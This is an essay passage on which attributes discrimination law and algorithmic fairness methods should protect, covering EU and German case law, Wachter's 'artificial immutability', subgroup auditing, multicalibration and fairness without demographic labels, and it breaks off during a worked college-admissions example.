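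Article 3 of the German Basic Law, the country's constitution, combines an open guarantee of equality with a closed list of protected attributes. Its first paragraph makes everyone equal before the law and names no grounds. The third paragraph contains the list, which includes sex, parentage, race, language, faith and political opinions, and a separate sentence forbids disfavouring anyone because of disability. The Constitutional Court uses the list as a guide to the first paragraph. The more closely an unlisted attribute resembles the listed ones, and the less people can change it, the stronger the state's reasons for treating people differently must be. In 2009 the court applied a strict test to sexual orientation, which is not on the list, in a case about survivors' pensions. Article 3 binds the state directly, while German banks and employers are mainly subject to a 2006 statute with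 its own closed list.

### Who decides, and at what cost

Closed lists leave the choice of grounds to legislators. In the EU, all the governments in the Council must agree on that choice, and the European Parliament must consent. The treaty clause that gives them this power covers only sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, so legislators could not use it to protect the poor.

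The advantage of a closed list is certainty. An employer can read it before designing a hiring system, and a rejected applicant can read it before paying a lawyer. Under an open law, both may have to wait years for guidance, because judges can rule only on the cases people bring. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius also value the symbolic force of a list. When elected politicians add sexual orientation to a statute, they publicly reject discrimination on that ground, with more democratic legitimacy than a court has. The symbolism can also do harm, because people may infer that discrimination on an unlisted ground is less serious.

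The main drawback of closed lists is their limited reach. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) reviews cases where the EU's Court of Justice refused to go beyond the grounds listed in the directives. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the court held that sickness was not a ground and did not automatically count as a disability. In *Kaltoft* (2014), which concerned a Danish childminder who thought he had lost his job because of his weight, it held that obesity was not a ground either, though it could amount to a disability in some cases. In *Coleman* (2008), the court protected a mother whose employer allegedly treated her badly because of her son's disability, but it stressed that the list was exhaustive and that she could succeed because disability was already on it.

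A subtler problem arises when a rule disadvantages people through a combination of grounds. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. His pension scheme required members to have married or entered a civil partnership before they turned 60, and Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until he was past that age. A younger gay man could have met the condition, as could a straight man of Parris's age. In 2016 the court found no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, and it refused to recognise a new category combining the two.

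Closed exemptions can also be too rigid. Dutch blood banks used to turn away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. This looked like direct discrimination by sexual orientation, for which Dutch equality law had no public-health exemption. According to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the Equal Treatment Commission avoided this problem by deciding that the rule concerned sexual behaviour and so discriminated only indirectly, which allowed it to accept public health as a justification. The result may have been sensible, but a company with worse motives can use the same reasoning, and it removes some of the certainty that was the closed system's main advantage.

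An open law avoids these difficulties, but judges who apply it still end up ranking the grounds, and one has to read their judgments to find the ranking. The European Court of Human Rights demands "very weighty" reasons for unequal treatment by ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, and accepts weaker reasons for other grounds. In *Bah v. United Kingdom* (2011), it required less justification for unequal treatment by immigration status than by nationality, because people usually have some choice about migrating.

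### Car insurance at number 4A

Some Dutch insurers charged drivers more for car insurance if their house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the companies had found a correlation between these addresses and accidents. An insurer does not need to know why the correlation exists if it helps predict claims, but a driver may reasonably ask how her house number is relevant to her driving.

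Wachter calls people whom a model sorts in this way an algorithmic group. She distinguishes groups that anyone can understand but few laws protect, such as dog owners and video gamers, from groups that make no sense to a human observer. A model might group people by mouse movements or by particular pixels in their photographs. It might also use an understandable feature, such as the words people use on social media, but draw the boundaries between groups in ways nobody could explain. Her real examples include lenders that consider how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters on a form. Job applicants have also done better if they applied through Chrome instead of a browser that came with their computer.

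Some of these features may be proxies for protected characteristics. If 30% of Dutch drivers from an ethnic minority lived at addresses with a letter, compared with 15% of other drivers, the surcharge would fall disproportionately on the minority, and a driver might have an ordinary claim of indirect discrimination. But she would need those figures to bring it, and insurers have little incentive to collect them. The case is harder if people at addresses like 4A have the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnic origins as everyone else, because directives with a closed list of protected characteristics then give the driver no protection.

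She may still have a legitimate complaint. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an American online shop that charged more in rural areas, where customers had few other shops nearby. Since rural Americans are poorer on average, the richer customers paid less. The shop probably did not intend this, but its prices still widened an existing inequality.

In another of their examples, a correct prediction about a group is unfair to most of its members. An electricity company finds that 5% of customers with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years disappear owing about €1,000 each. It therefore asks everyone in the group for a €1,000 deposit, but asks other customers for only €100. The expected loss is €50 per customer in the group, and 95% of them will never miss a payment. Alice, who is in the group and has always paid her bills, still has to pay the €1,000 deposit.

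Most of the moral criteria for protecting a characteristic give little reason to protect Alice or the driver at 4A. People with a letter in their house number have no long history of oppression, and strangers do not treat them differently in shops or at work. Wachter thinks the criterion of irrelevance does not help either, because a model that searches enough data can make almost anything relevant. If people who like the colour green repay their loans more often, a preference for green becomes relevant to lending.

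### Artificial immutability

Wachter concludes that algorithmic groups do not fit existing theories of discrimination law, but argues that they deserve its protection anyway. Her argument has five steps:

1. Theorists who disagree about whether discrimination law serves equality, liberty or dignity mostly agree that it should help people pursue their goals and obtain basic goods such as education, work, credit and housing.
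2. To pursue their goals, people need some control over the criteria that others use to judge them. A pupil who knows that universities look at grades can study harder.
3. The law is wary of immutable characteristics because people have no control over them.
4. People have no effective control over their membership of algorithmic groups either.
5. Therefore, algorithmic groups suffer the same kind of harm as groups the law already protects, and the law should treat their defining characteristics as immutable.

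The fourth step is new. Wachter calls this lack of control "artificial immutability" because it comes from how a model works rather than from birth or genes, and she identifies five sources of it.

The first is opacity, since people may not know that a model has grouped them, or how. The second is vagueness. A bank might tell an applicant that her online behaviour counts without telling her what good behaviour is. The third is instability, since a model that keeps learning may reward something this year and penalise it next year. Fourth, some data are involuntary or invisible, such as the eye movements that software records in a video interview. Fifth, many groups match no existing social concept, so their members have no words for what they would have to change.

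Publishing the criteria is therefore not enough, because a candidate who learns that the software tracks her eyes still has little control over how they move. Wachter wants decision criteria to be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and to have a proven or at least intuitive connection with what they predict.

Her theory applies well to eye movements but less well to the driver at 4A. The surcharge was opaque until people found out about it, but then the driver knew exactly which feature counted against her. The rule was not vague, nothing suggests that it kept changing, and she had given the insurer her address herself. There is no common word for people with a letter in their house number, but everyone can understand the idea. She could even escape the surcharge by moving. It would be absurd to expect her to do that for cheaper car insurance, but the reason has little to do with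 algorithms. People give the same reason for protecting religion, that some choices are too important or too burdensome to demand.

The third step also has the same problem as ordinary immutability, because it is often reasonable to consider things that people cannot change, such as a pilot's eyesight. Wachter accepts this. She claims only to show that people lack control, and leaves open whether a particular use of an uncontrollable characteristic is justified. To judge that, she relies on a "right to reasonable inferences", which she developed with Brent Mittelstadt. An organisation would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and reliable. People could also challenge an inference afterwards.

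The Dutch insurer might pass the accuracy test, since the correlation could be real. Whether it passed the other two would depend on what counts as an acceptable basis, and the driver and the insurer disagree about that.

However, we have good reason to connect control with the demand for a sensible link between a criterion and an outcome. Suppose a lender announces that Chrome users get better interest rates. Other applicants will switch to Chrome, and browser choice will soon stop predicting who repays. If the lender announces that it rewards people for paying off old debts, the criterion stays useful, because having fewer debts makes it easier to repay a new loan. Requiring lenders to use criteria that people can act on would thus push them towards features that help to cause repayment.

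### Does "discrimination" fit?

A more cautious response defines discrimination as systematically disadvantaging a group. Society need not recognise the group, so people at lettered addresses could in principle face discrimination. But a higher premium from a few car insurers is not yet a systematic disadvantage. On this view, it is too early to protect these people as a group unless there is evidence that they are also disadvantaged by lenders, landlords and employers.

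This seems right about the driver at 4A, who can go to another insurer. Wachter's own account partly supports it, since she notes that algorithmic groups may exist only briefly and that a person may belong to one in a single transaction. A model's instability makes it harder for people to plan, which supports her theory, but it also makes lasting disadvantage to one group less likely.

This evidence would be hard to obtain. Women know they belong to the same group, so they can compare their experiences of pay. People whom a model groups by scrolling speed cannot identify one another, and no statistical office counts them. The lack of evidence that they suffer a systematic disadvantage is therefore only weak evidence that they don't.

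One can avoid some of this difficulty by protecting individuals instead. The aim would be to prevent the same person from losing out repeatedly, whatever group a model puts her in. Suppose five lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their errors and criteria are unrelated, all five will refuse only about 3 applicants in 10,000. If they all buy the same model and use the same cut-off, they will all refuse the same 2,000. A regulator could measure these repeated refusals without naming the group or knowing which features put people in it. Wachter cites a related argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who think an isolated arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem but arbitrary exclusion on a large scale needs a justification.

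This kind of protection would help the driver at 4A only if most insurers used the letter. It would not address her complaint that the letter has nothing to do with her driving. On the cautious view, she may have been treated oddly, perhaps even unfairly, but discrimination law is the wrong remedy.

### A list of examples and a duty to justify

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would give her a remedy. For algorithmic decisions, they recommend a semi-closed list of grounds with open exemptions. For discrimination law in general, they prefer the exemptions to be semi-closed too, because examples of acceptable reasons help companies and courts. But the same algorithmic techniques are used in online pricing, policing, hiring and medical diagnosis, and no legislature could write a useful set of examples for all of them.

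Under their system, the driver could challenge the surcharge directly, without linking the surcharge to ethnicity. The court would compare the letter in her address with the listed grounds. If it found a similar pattern of prejudice or stereotyping, the insurer would need weighty reasons to justify the surcharge. Otherwise, the insurer would need only an ordinary reasonable justification, but it would still have to show that the surcharge served a legitimate aim, was necessary for that aim, and was proportionate to the disadvantage.

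Suppose drivers at lettered addresses cost the insurer €440 a year in claims, while others of the same age and in the same district cost €400. Charging them an extra €40 would probably be proportionate, but charging an extra €200 would not. If the difference disappeared once the insurer accounted for mileage, it would not need the letter and should ask about mileage instead. Alice could make a similar argument about her deposit, saying that the company treats reliable and unreliable customers alike and asking it to look at her payment history.

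This handles the Dutch case better than artificial immutability does, because the driver does not have to prove that she lacks control over her address. In principle, it also covers groups that nobody can describe, since the company must justify the difference in treatment whatever produced it. Under both proposals, though, the outcome depends mostly on the test of justification, which a court could apply strictly or leniently.

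The proposal depends heavily on how courts read the list. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a semi-closed list would let people challenge distinctions by car brand or postcode. But they acknowledge that the European Court of Human Rights does not accept every distinction as an "other status", and a court that followed its example might decide that a letter in a house number is too unlike race or religion to count. A legislature that wanted to help the driver would have to make clear that the listed examples affect how strong the company's justification must be, not whether it needs one.

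Existing semi-closed provisions would not help her much either. People can use Article 14 of the Convention only in connection with another Convention right, and can bring complaints to the Strasbourg court only against states. Article 21 of the Charter applies only where EU institutions or member states are implementing EU law. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore want national legislators to adopt a general clause that people can invoke against companies as well as public authorities. They would keep the existing closed laws and use the clause to cover cases those laws miss. They argue against a separate equality law for AI or simply adding new grounds to the closed lists.

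They concede that their system offers limited legal certainty. A company whose model uses hundreds of features could not know in advance which differences a court would accept, and courts might have to hear many trivial complaints. These drawbacks may be acceptable for loans, jobs and insurance, but they are harder to defend for a shop that offers some customers a discount on shoes. Even a generous right to a justification does little for a driver who never learns why her premium is high.

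### Whom do researchers check?

Legal lists also influence which groups researchers study, even where no law requires it. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024. They recorded which characteristics the studies used to define groups:

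| Characteristics used | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Protected characteristics | 90% |
| Socioeconomic factors | 19% |
| Clinical factors | 14% |
| Factors in the health system or institution | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some studies used several kinds. About 66 of the 73 studies used protected characteristics, and about four looked at the health system or institution.

Mahamadou and colleagues consider this too narrow because it assumes that researchers already know who is at risk. For example, a hypothetical model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment could work equally well for men and women and for every ethnic group, but badly for patients who depend on a hospital bus. If the clinic double-booked the appointments it expected patients to miss, bus riders who did arrive would have to wait. A comparison by sex and ethnicity might never reveal the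 problem.

The 90% figure alone does not show that researchers chose badly. Hospitals often record sex, age and ethnicity, and there is plenty of evidence that medicine has served some groups defined by these attributes worse than others. To show that the narrow focus does harm, researchers would have to find groups outside the usual list for whom the models perform worse.

One way to look for such groups is to consult people with a stake in an AI system. Mahamadou and colleagues did this in three case studies at Stanford Health Care, as part of an ethical assessment meant mainly to bring out conflicts between stakeholders' values. The process also helped to identify vulnerable groups specific to each case, which developers could then take into account. This is evidence that consultation can produce candidates for a list, but finding out whether a model treats those groups worse requires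 measurement.

Consultation works for groups like the bus passengers, whom a nurse or a receptionist could easily name. It is much less likely to find patients for whom a model makes errors because of a pattern of pixels in their scans, since neither the patients nor their doctors know that the group exists. Finding them would require an automated search through the model's errors.

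## Why data cannot settle which attributes are protected

If software can search a model's errors for groups that nobody has thought of, it may seem that nobody needs to draw up a list of protected attributes. The argument that someone must do so runs as follows:

1. People differ in countless attributes.
2. Data can show which attributes correlate with an outcome, and sometimes which ones cause it.
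3. No fact of this kind determines which differences a decision-maker may hold against a person.
4. Therefore, a list of protected attributes needs at least one value premise, meaning a claim about what ought to count.

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues argue similarly that people have infinitely many qualities, so no two are equal in every respect, and that it takes a "normative stipulation" to make some of their differences irrelevant.

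### The three premises

The first premise is true of people but not of records. German Credit, a dataset that researchers often use to test fairness methods, describes each of 1,000 people by 20 features. A computer can easily check all 20, but somebody chose which features to include. If a bank does not record disability, nobody can learn from its records how it treats disabled applicants.

The second premise is a large concession about what data can show, because causes are much harder to establish than correlations. Making it strengthens the argument, since the conclusion then holds even for a bank that knows exactly why each borrower repaid or defaulted.

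The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose that women repay 5 percentage points less often than men, that people who missed a payment last year repay 5 points less often than people who did not, and that both differences are causal. Many people would let the bank count the missed payment but not the applicant's sex. If the size and cause of a difference determined which attributes are protected, they would have to let the bank count both or neither.

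Further facts about an attribute are relevant only given a principle. For example, banks long refused to lend to women, whereas a missed payment is something the borrower did. These facts matter if lenders should not add to past exclusion, but someone who rejects that principle can accept all the facts. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

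Some philosophers doubt that facts and values can be neatly separated, because words like "cruel" both describe and evaluate. They may be right, but a bank's data would contain such a word only if somebody had already made the value judgement.

Data alone cannot settle which attributes are protected, but they can help. For example, someone who accepts Khaitan's view that the law should remove lasting group disadvantage needs a great deal of data to find out which groups suffer it.

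### Why nobody can protect every attribute

Protecting every attribute by requiring equal acceptance rates for all groups would avoid the choice, but many groups would be too small to compare. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can specify "yes", specify "no", or ignore each attribute, which makes 3^20 groups, or about 3.5 billion. About a million of these (2^20) specify every attribute, so a bank with a million applicants would have an average of about one applicant in each.

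Faster computers would help with the counting, but any bank that rejects applicants would still have a group with an acceptance rate of zero. If it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, the other 300 are such a group. Treating "rejected" as an outcome and not an attribute does not solve this if the records are detailed enough to tell all the applicants apart. Each rejected applicant is then the only person with some combination of attributes, and that combination has an acceptance rate of zero. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about errors, noting that one could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

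A bank that selects borrowers by any method other than a lottery will treat some groups unequally. A lottery would give every applicant the same chance, but it would ignore whether they can repay, so someone has to decide which inequalities matter.

### Searching for badly served groups

Five objections remain. Each is a proposal to avoid the value judgement, either by getting the list of protected attributes some other way or by doing without a list. The most technical proposal is to let an algorithm find the groups.

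In an example from Kearns and colleagues, 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for something, and a model accepts all the black men and all the white women. It accepts half of the applicants of each sex and each race, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in practice, common fairness methods often satisfy a constraint for each attribute separately while substantially violating it for combinations of attributes.

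Their solution uses two programs. A Learner fits a model, and an Auditor searches the combinations of protected attributes for the group with the worst disparity. The Learner is then penalized for that disparity and adjusts the model, and the two repeat this thousands of times. Kearns and colleagues tried it on data about 1,994 American communities to predict which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. Guessing "low crime" every time would be wrong for about 30% of communities. Their models ranged from an error of about 21% with no measured unfairness to about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025.

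That last number is a group's size multiplied by the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, where size means the group's low-crime communities as a share of all communities. A group with a size of 10% and a gap of 25 percentage points scores 0.025. But a group with a size of 1% can never score more than 0.01, even if the model wrongly labels all of its low-crime communities as dangerous. The measure therefore gives small groups little protection, which is a value choice, though there are statistical reasons for it.

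The Auditor also needs somebody to pick the protected attributes. It can search an enormous number of groups, but only groups built from those attributes. Kearns and colleagues gave it 18 of the dataset's 122 features, mostly about race, such as the ethnic make-up of the population and the police force. They remark that other features, including ones about gender, arguably deserve protection too.

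Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, remove this restriction. In their motivating example, people in a poor community seldom repay loans, so a lender gives everyone there the same low score. The score is right on average, but it is unfair to the members who would repay. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires scores to be accurate within every group in a large collection. For each group S and each score v,

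|v − average true probability among the members of S who score v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. An algorithm looks for a group and a score that break this rule, corrects the score, and repeats until it finds no more. The collection can include every sufficiently large group that a simple program could pick out from the data, whether or not the group has anything to do with sex or race. The method costs almost nothing in accuracy, because large corrections make the predictions better.

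Multicalibration is a good answer to one kind of unfairness. If a model underestimates how often night-shift workers repay, lenders can correct the scores without deciding whether night work deserves protection. But multicalibration only protects people from inaccurate predictions. If employers underpay women, and women repay less often as a result, a multicalibrated model will accurately give them lower scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data, and that preferential treatment may be appropriate where past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. Relying on multicalibration alone assumes that lenders owe applicants only accuracy, and anyone who thinks they owe some applicants more has to say which ones.

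### Fairness without group labels

A related proposal is to train a model that serves everyone tolerably well without knowing who belongs to which group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses systems such as speech recognisers. These usually learn to minimise average error, so they can do badly for people with a minority accent. These speakers may stop using the system, which then has even less of their speech to learn from.

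Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that each group makes up at least some share a of the users. They then minimise the worst average error that can result from giving some users more weight and others less, within a limit of

r = (1/a − 1)²

on how far the weights may depart from the real population. In effect, the method ignores people whose errors are below a threshold and concentrates on the largest errors. If a is 20%, r is 16, and if a is 10%, r is 81. Protecting smaller groups therefore means guarding against many more possible populations, which can make the model too cautious.

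The researchers tested the method on a keyboard that suggests the next word. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers who used it to copy tweets in either African-American or standard American English. In simulations based on these responses, median satisfaction among users of the African-American dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the keyboard rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for users of standard American English.

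Hashimoto and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions, because the groups it implicitly protects may not be the ones known to have suffered discrimination. In lending, for instance, a model's predictions might be least accurate for people with unusual careers, some of them rich. The method also adopts John Rawls's principle that an arrangement should do as well as possible by its worst-off group, so someone who cares about the gap between groups would want a different method. Hashimoto and colleagues mention several criticisms of the principle and leave that debate to others.

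Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, worry that the largest errors may be noise, such as mistakes in the records. They add a second model that looks for patterns in the first model's errors and gives more weight to people who fit those patterns. Neither model has access to race or sex. The table compares the first model's results within a group with and without this reweighting. Each figure is the probability that the model scores a random group member with the outcome above a random member without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

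| Prediction | Worst-off group, ordinary training | Worst-off group, reweighted | Smallest group, ordinary training | Smallest group, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.942 |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.832 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.774 | 0.785 |

The method helped most on the income data. It did not help the worst-off group in the COMPAS data, where Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the records of reoffending are unreliable. Race was also harder to infer from the other features in COMPAS, where a simple model guessed it correctly for 61% of people, compared with 90% in the income data.

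This table groups people by race and sex. Lahoti and colleagues removed these attributes for training but needed them to find out whether the method had worked. They point out that this makes such methods hard to evaluate in real applications, where the attributes are missing. The results might have been different if they had compared people by postcode or disability. Designers therefore need a list of protected attributes to say that a model is fair, even if they trained it without one.

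### Discovering causes

Causal discovery methods produce a candidate causal graph from a table of data. An engineer might hope to use this graph to separate the features that affect repayment from those that are only correlated with it, and so decide which ones to ignore.

The data alone cannot show which causal graph is right. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) stress in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that the causes of an inequality depend on the real-world context and on how people collected the data. They give the example of bank clerks who are more lenient about deadlines with men than with women. The bank's records will then show more late payments by women, just as they would if women really paid later.

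A correct causal graph would not be enough either. Debt causes people to default, and in a country that underpays women, being a woman may do so too, so an engineer cannot separate the two attributes by checking which ones cause default. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) describes two ways to define fairness with a causal graph. One treats every effect of a protected attribute as illegitimate, and the other, more general one distinguishes discriminatory paths from acceptable ones. Suppose sex affects repayment through hourly pay and through hours worked. Someone who thinks that women freely choose shorter hours may accept the path through hours, while someone who thinks that a lack of childcare forces them to work less may not, even if both agree on the graph. Both definitions also require someone to have already marked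 sex as a protected attribute.

### Copying the law

For an engineer, copying the legal list is probably the most sensible of the five proposals. Elected legislators have more authority than she does to decide which attributes to protect, and her employer has to obey the law anyway. But the list still depends on the legislators' value judgement, and the engineer makes another when she decides that their list is good enough for her system.

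The law is not always a good enough guide to which attributes to protect. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, accepts that copying the law would keep the list from growing forever, but objects that it would leave out attributes that deserve protection and do not yet have it. Many countries added sexual orientation and gender identity only recently. In 1960, US federal statutes contained no general ban on race or sex discrimination in private employment. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024), in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, likewise consider the law only an initial guide, and note that the list could be endless, depending on what one counts as morally wrong.

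Legal lists of protected attributes also differ, for example on whether they include income from welfare payments. A bank that operates in both the United States and the EU must decide whether to protect this attribute everywhere or only where the law requires it.

### Asking the public

The last proposal treats the value judgement as a fact about people that researchers can measure. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to the features that courts use to predict crime. Such work can show that people's views are more complicated than a list of forbidden attributes.

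In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) tested experimentally whether people want algorithms to ignore race and gender. Many respondents said they did, but they no longer saw it as a moral requirement when ignoring these attributes would harm marginalised groups. The effect was similar in size among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers. Respondents appear to have wanted algorithms to ignore race because they expected this to help disadvantaged people. Asking respondents only whether an algorithm may use race would not have revealed this.

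A newer study let people write their own rules. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, recruited 18 people with no training in AI and gave them a model that rated applicants in the German Credit data. In sessions of about 95 minutes, the participants first said what fairness meant to them and then turned their ideas into tests that a computer could run on the model. They produced 47 tests:

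| Kind of test | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules about how the model may use features | 18 |
| An existing fairness measure | 15 |
| A combination of existing measures | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |

Of the 15 tests that applied an existing measure, only two concerned legally protected attributes, one age and the other gender. The other 13 concerned features such as the applicant's type of job, and one participant wanted to protect unskilled workers. Participants may still have cared about gender, which came up in several tests outside these 15. One of those would have banned the model from using gender, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant had a telephone.

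The participants disagreed about which attributes to protect, and even about what protection should involve. Nine wanted to exclude certain features from the model altogether, while eight would allow them if they had little or no influence. The 18 participants were recruited through a university and can't represent the public, but their answers show how far ordinary people's lists can differ from the usual one.

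Turning opinions into a list of protected attributes requires deciding whose opinions to collect and how to combine them, and larger samples would not settle either question. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, almost all from Western democracies and 23 of them from the United States, so a list based on them would mostly reflect American opinion. If 55% of the public would let banks consider age, but 80% of people over 70 would not, those figures do not determine whether the people most affected should have a larger say.

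Using a survey to choose protected attributes assumes, above all, that the majority should decide. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people. A survey on protected attributes that year would have measured public opinion accurately, but few people today would want to follow its results.

### Categories and combinations

Even when everyone agrees that an attribute belongs on the list, someone still has to divide it into categories. Suppose a bank's approvals vary with age as follows:

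| Age | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 100 | 50 |
| 25–39 | 100 | 90 |
| 40–64 | 100 | 90 |
| 65 and over | 100 | 50 |

An auditor who compares people under 40 with people over 40 finds that the bank approves 70% of each group, and reports no disparity. An auditor who compares people under 25 with everyone else finds approval rates of 50% and 77%. Research on credit usually protects only the young, but a participant in the study by Luo and colleagues wanted to protect both people under 25 and people over 65. Comparing those two groups combined with everyone else gives approval rates of 50% and 90%.

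A computer could try every way of dividing people into groups and find the one with the largest gap, but that gap is not necessarily the most unfair. If the table included children, their approval rate would be zero, and nobody would object. Bian and You warn more generally that reducing an attribute with many values to two can hide the extent of discrimination.

Sometimes the data lack the category that matters. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, on body scanners at American airports. Before the scan, an officer has to press a button for "male" or "female", and the machine then compares the passenger's body with what is typical for that sex. Either way, the machine is likely to flag part of Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious. An auditor comparing false alarms across genders could not include nonbinary passengers, because the system has no such category. Kong concludes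 that people have to decide politically whether a group is relevant before they can study it statistically.

Decker and colleagues go further and criticise fixed categories themselves. A category like skin colour may not match how people identify themselves, which can depend on culture and social context. They suggest that designers also work with personas, fictional people with a combination of identities, goals and circumstances, developed with the people the system will affect. Personas may help designers notice problems, but someone still has to choose them, and Decker and colleagues concede that personas can reproduce stereotypes too.

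Combining attributes raises the same issue. The best-known evidence that combinations matter comes from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three companies' face recognition systems. Kong reports the error rates:

| Group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.0–0.3% |
| Black men | 0.7–12.0% |
| White women | 1.7–7.1% |
| Black women | 20.8–34.7% |

Separate figures for race and sex would have understated how badly the systems did for black women. Auditors could catch such gaps by checking every combination of protected attributes, but they would still miss groups defined by an attribute that isn't on the list. Kearns and colleagues describe a similar rule that Facebook once used to decide which groups its hate speech policy covered. A group counted if it could be defined using only protected attributes. The rule covered black women but would have left out black children, because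 age was not one of the attributes.

Kong argues that people who define fairness as equality between such groups face a dilemma. If they count every attribute that might matter, they have to keep dividing groups until only individuals remain. If they stop earlier, they have selected some groups and left out others, the same fault they found in audits that looked only at race. She imagines a company whose hiring algorithm favours Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast over Asian men with American citizenship and degrees from the West Coast. Should the second group be protected, or is the difference a coincidence? Checking only groups large enough for reliable statistics does not solve the problem, since a group may be small in the data because of discrimination.

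Kong proposes starting from structures of oppression, such as racism and sexism, and asking how they work together in a particular setting. This gives a reason to stop dividing people into smaller and smaller groups. Black women qualify because racism and sexism both affect them, while West Coast graduates probably do not, since no comparable structure holds them back. The proposal depends on facts about society and on a moral judgement about what counts as oppression, but relying on a moral judgement is a weakness only if every value judgement is arbitrary.

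### Normative does not mean arbitrary

Data cannot determine which attributes should be protected, but it does not follow that the choice is arbitrary. It might be, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on, where a country has to pick one but either would do, or there might be a right answer that data cannot provide.

Bothmann and colleagues use the word "stipulation", which blurs this distinction. On a weak reading, they mean only that someone has to fix a list before an automated system can run, which the argument from data supports. On a strong reading, a list is correct only because a society has settled on it. Some of their claims, such as that judgements of fairness vary with the system of norms, suggest the strong reading. They also note a growing consensus, at least in some parts of the world, about the unequal treatment of women and ethnic groups, but this fits either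 reading.

Moral realists reject the strong reading because they think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or decides. On their view, a society that allowed employers to turn away black applicants was mistaken about which attributes to protect, and corrected the mistake when it changed the law. On the strong reading, the society merely replaced one stipulation with another. Realism fits better with how people argue about these lists, since they give reasons and accuse each other of error. But this is only weak evidence, because people could argue this way even if there were no right answer.

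Some realists would also object to the third premise. They identify moral facts with natural facts, such as facts about what makes people's lives go well, so they think some facts do determine what a decision-maker may hold against a person. The premise still holds if it is read narrowly, as the claim that a complete record of who repaid and why would not reveal which natural facts are the moral ones.

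People who reject realism can still think some lists are better than others. If a legislature protects age because nobody chooses it, it should explain why it doesn't protect genetic features, which nobody chooses either. Data can also undermine the reasons for a list. In the dispute over obesity, for example, medical research on how far people can control their weight might do this.

Even a realist, who thinks there is a correct list of protected attributes, needs a procedure for choosing one, because people disagree about which list is correct and banks have to decide on applications in the meantime. A parliamentary vote can give a list authority without making it correct, much as a guilty verdict can bind an innocent defendant.

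## What neutrality towards an attribute can mean

Suppose a legislature has made ethnicity a protected attribute and a college wants to be neutral towards it. The college still has to decide what neutrality requires, because an attribute can be irrelevant to a prediction in more than one sense. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort the common fairness measures by these senses in *Null importance*. For example, a prediction formula may omit the attribute, its predictions may be statistically independent of the attribute, or changing the attribute may leave the predictions unchanged. A prediction can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

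People who say that a decision should ignore an attribute usually want the decision-maker to do one of four things:

1. Drop the attribute from the data.
2. Remove its direct effect on the outcome.
3. Remove its effects along the causal paths that someone judges unfair.
4. Remove all its effects, direct and indirect.

### Two places, four applicants

The college has two places on a course and four applicants. Ann and Ben belong to ethnic group P, Cara and Dev to group Q. The college knows each applicant's entrance exam score, X, and wants to predict their final result on the course, Y. Suppose this is the true causal model:

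X = 70 − 10A + U

Y = X/2 + 40 − 3A

A is 0 for members of P and 1 for members of Q. U stands for everything else that affects the entrance score, such as talent, and does not depend on ethnicity. Belonging to Q lowers an applicant's entrance score by 10 points, perhaps because Q's schools are worse. It also lowers the final result by 3 points at any given entrance score, perhaps because tutors give students from Q less help.

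| Applicant | Group | U | Entrance score | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | P | +4 | 74 | 77 |
| Ben | P | −2 | 68 | 74 |
| Cara | Q | +6 | 66 | 70 |
| Dev | Q | 0 | 60 | 67 |

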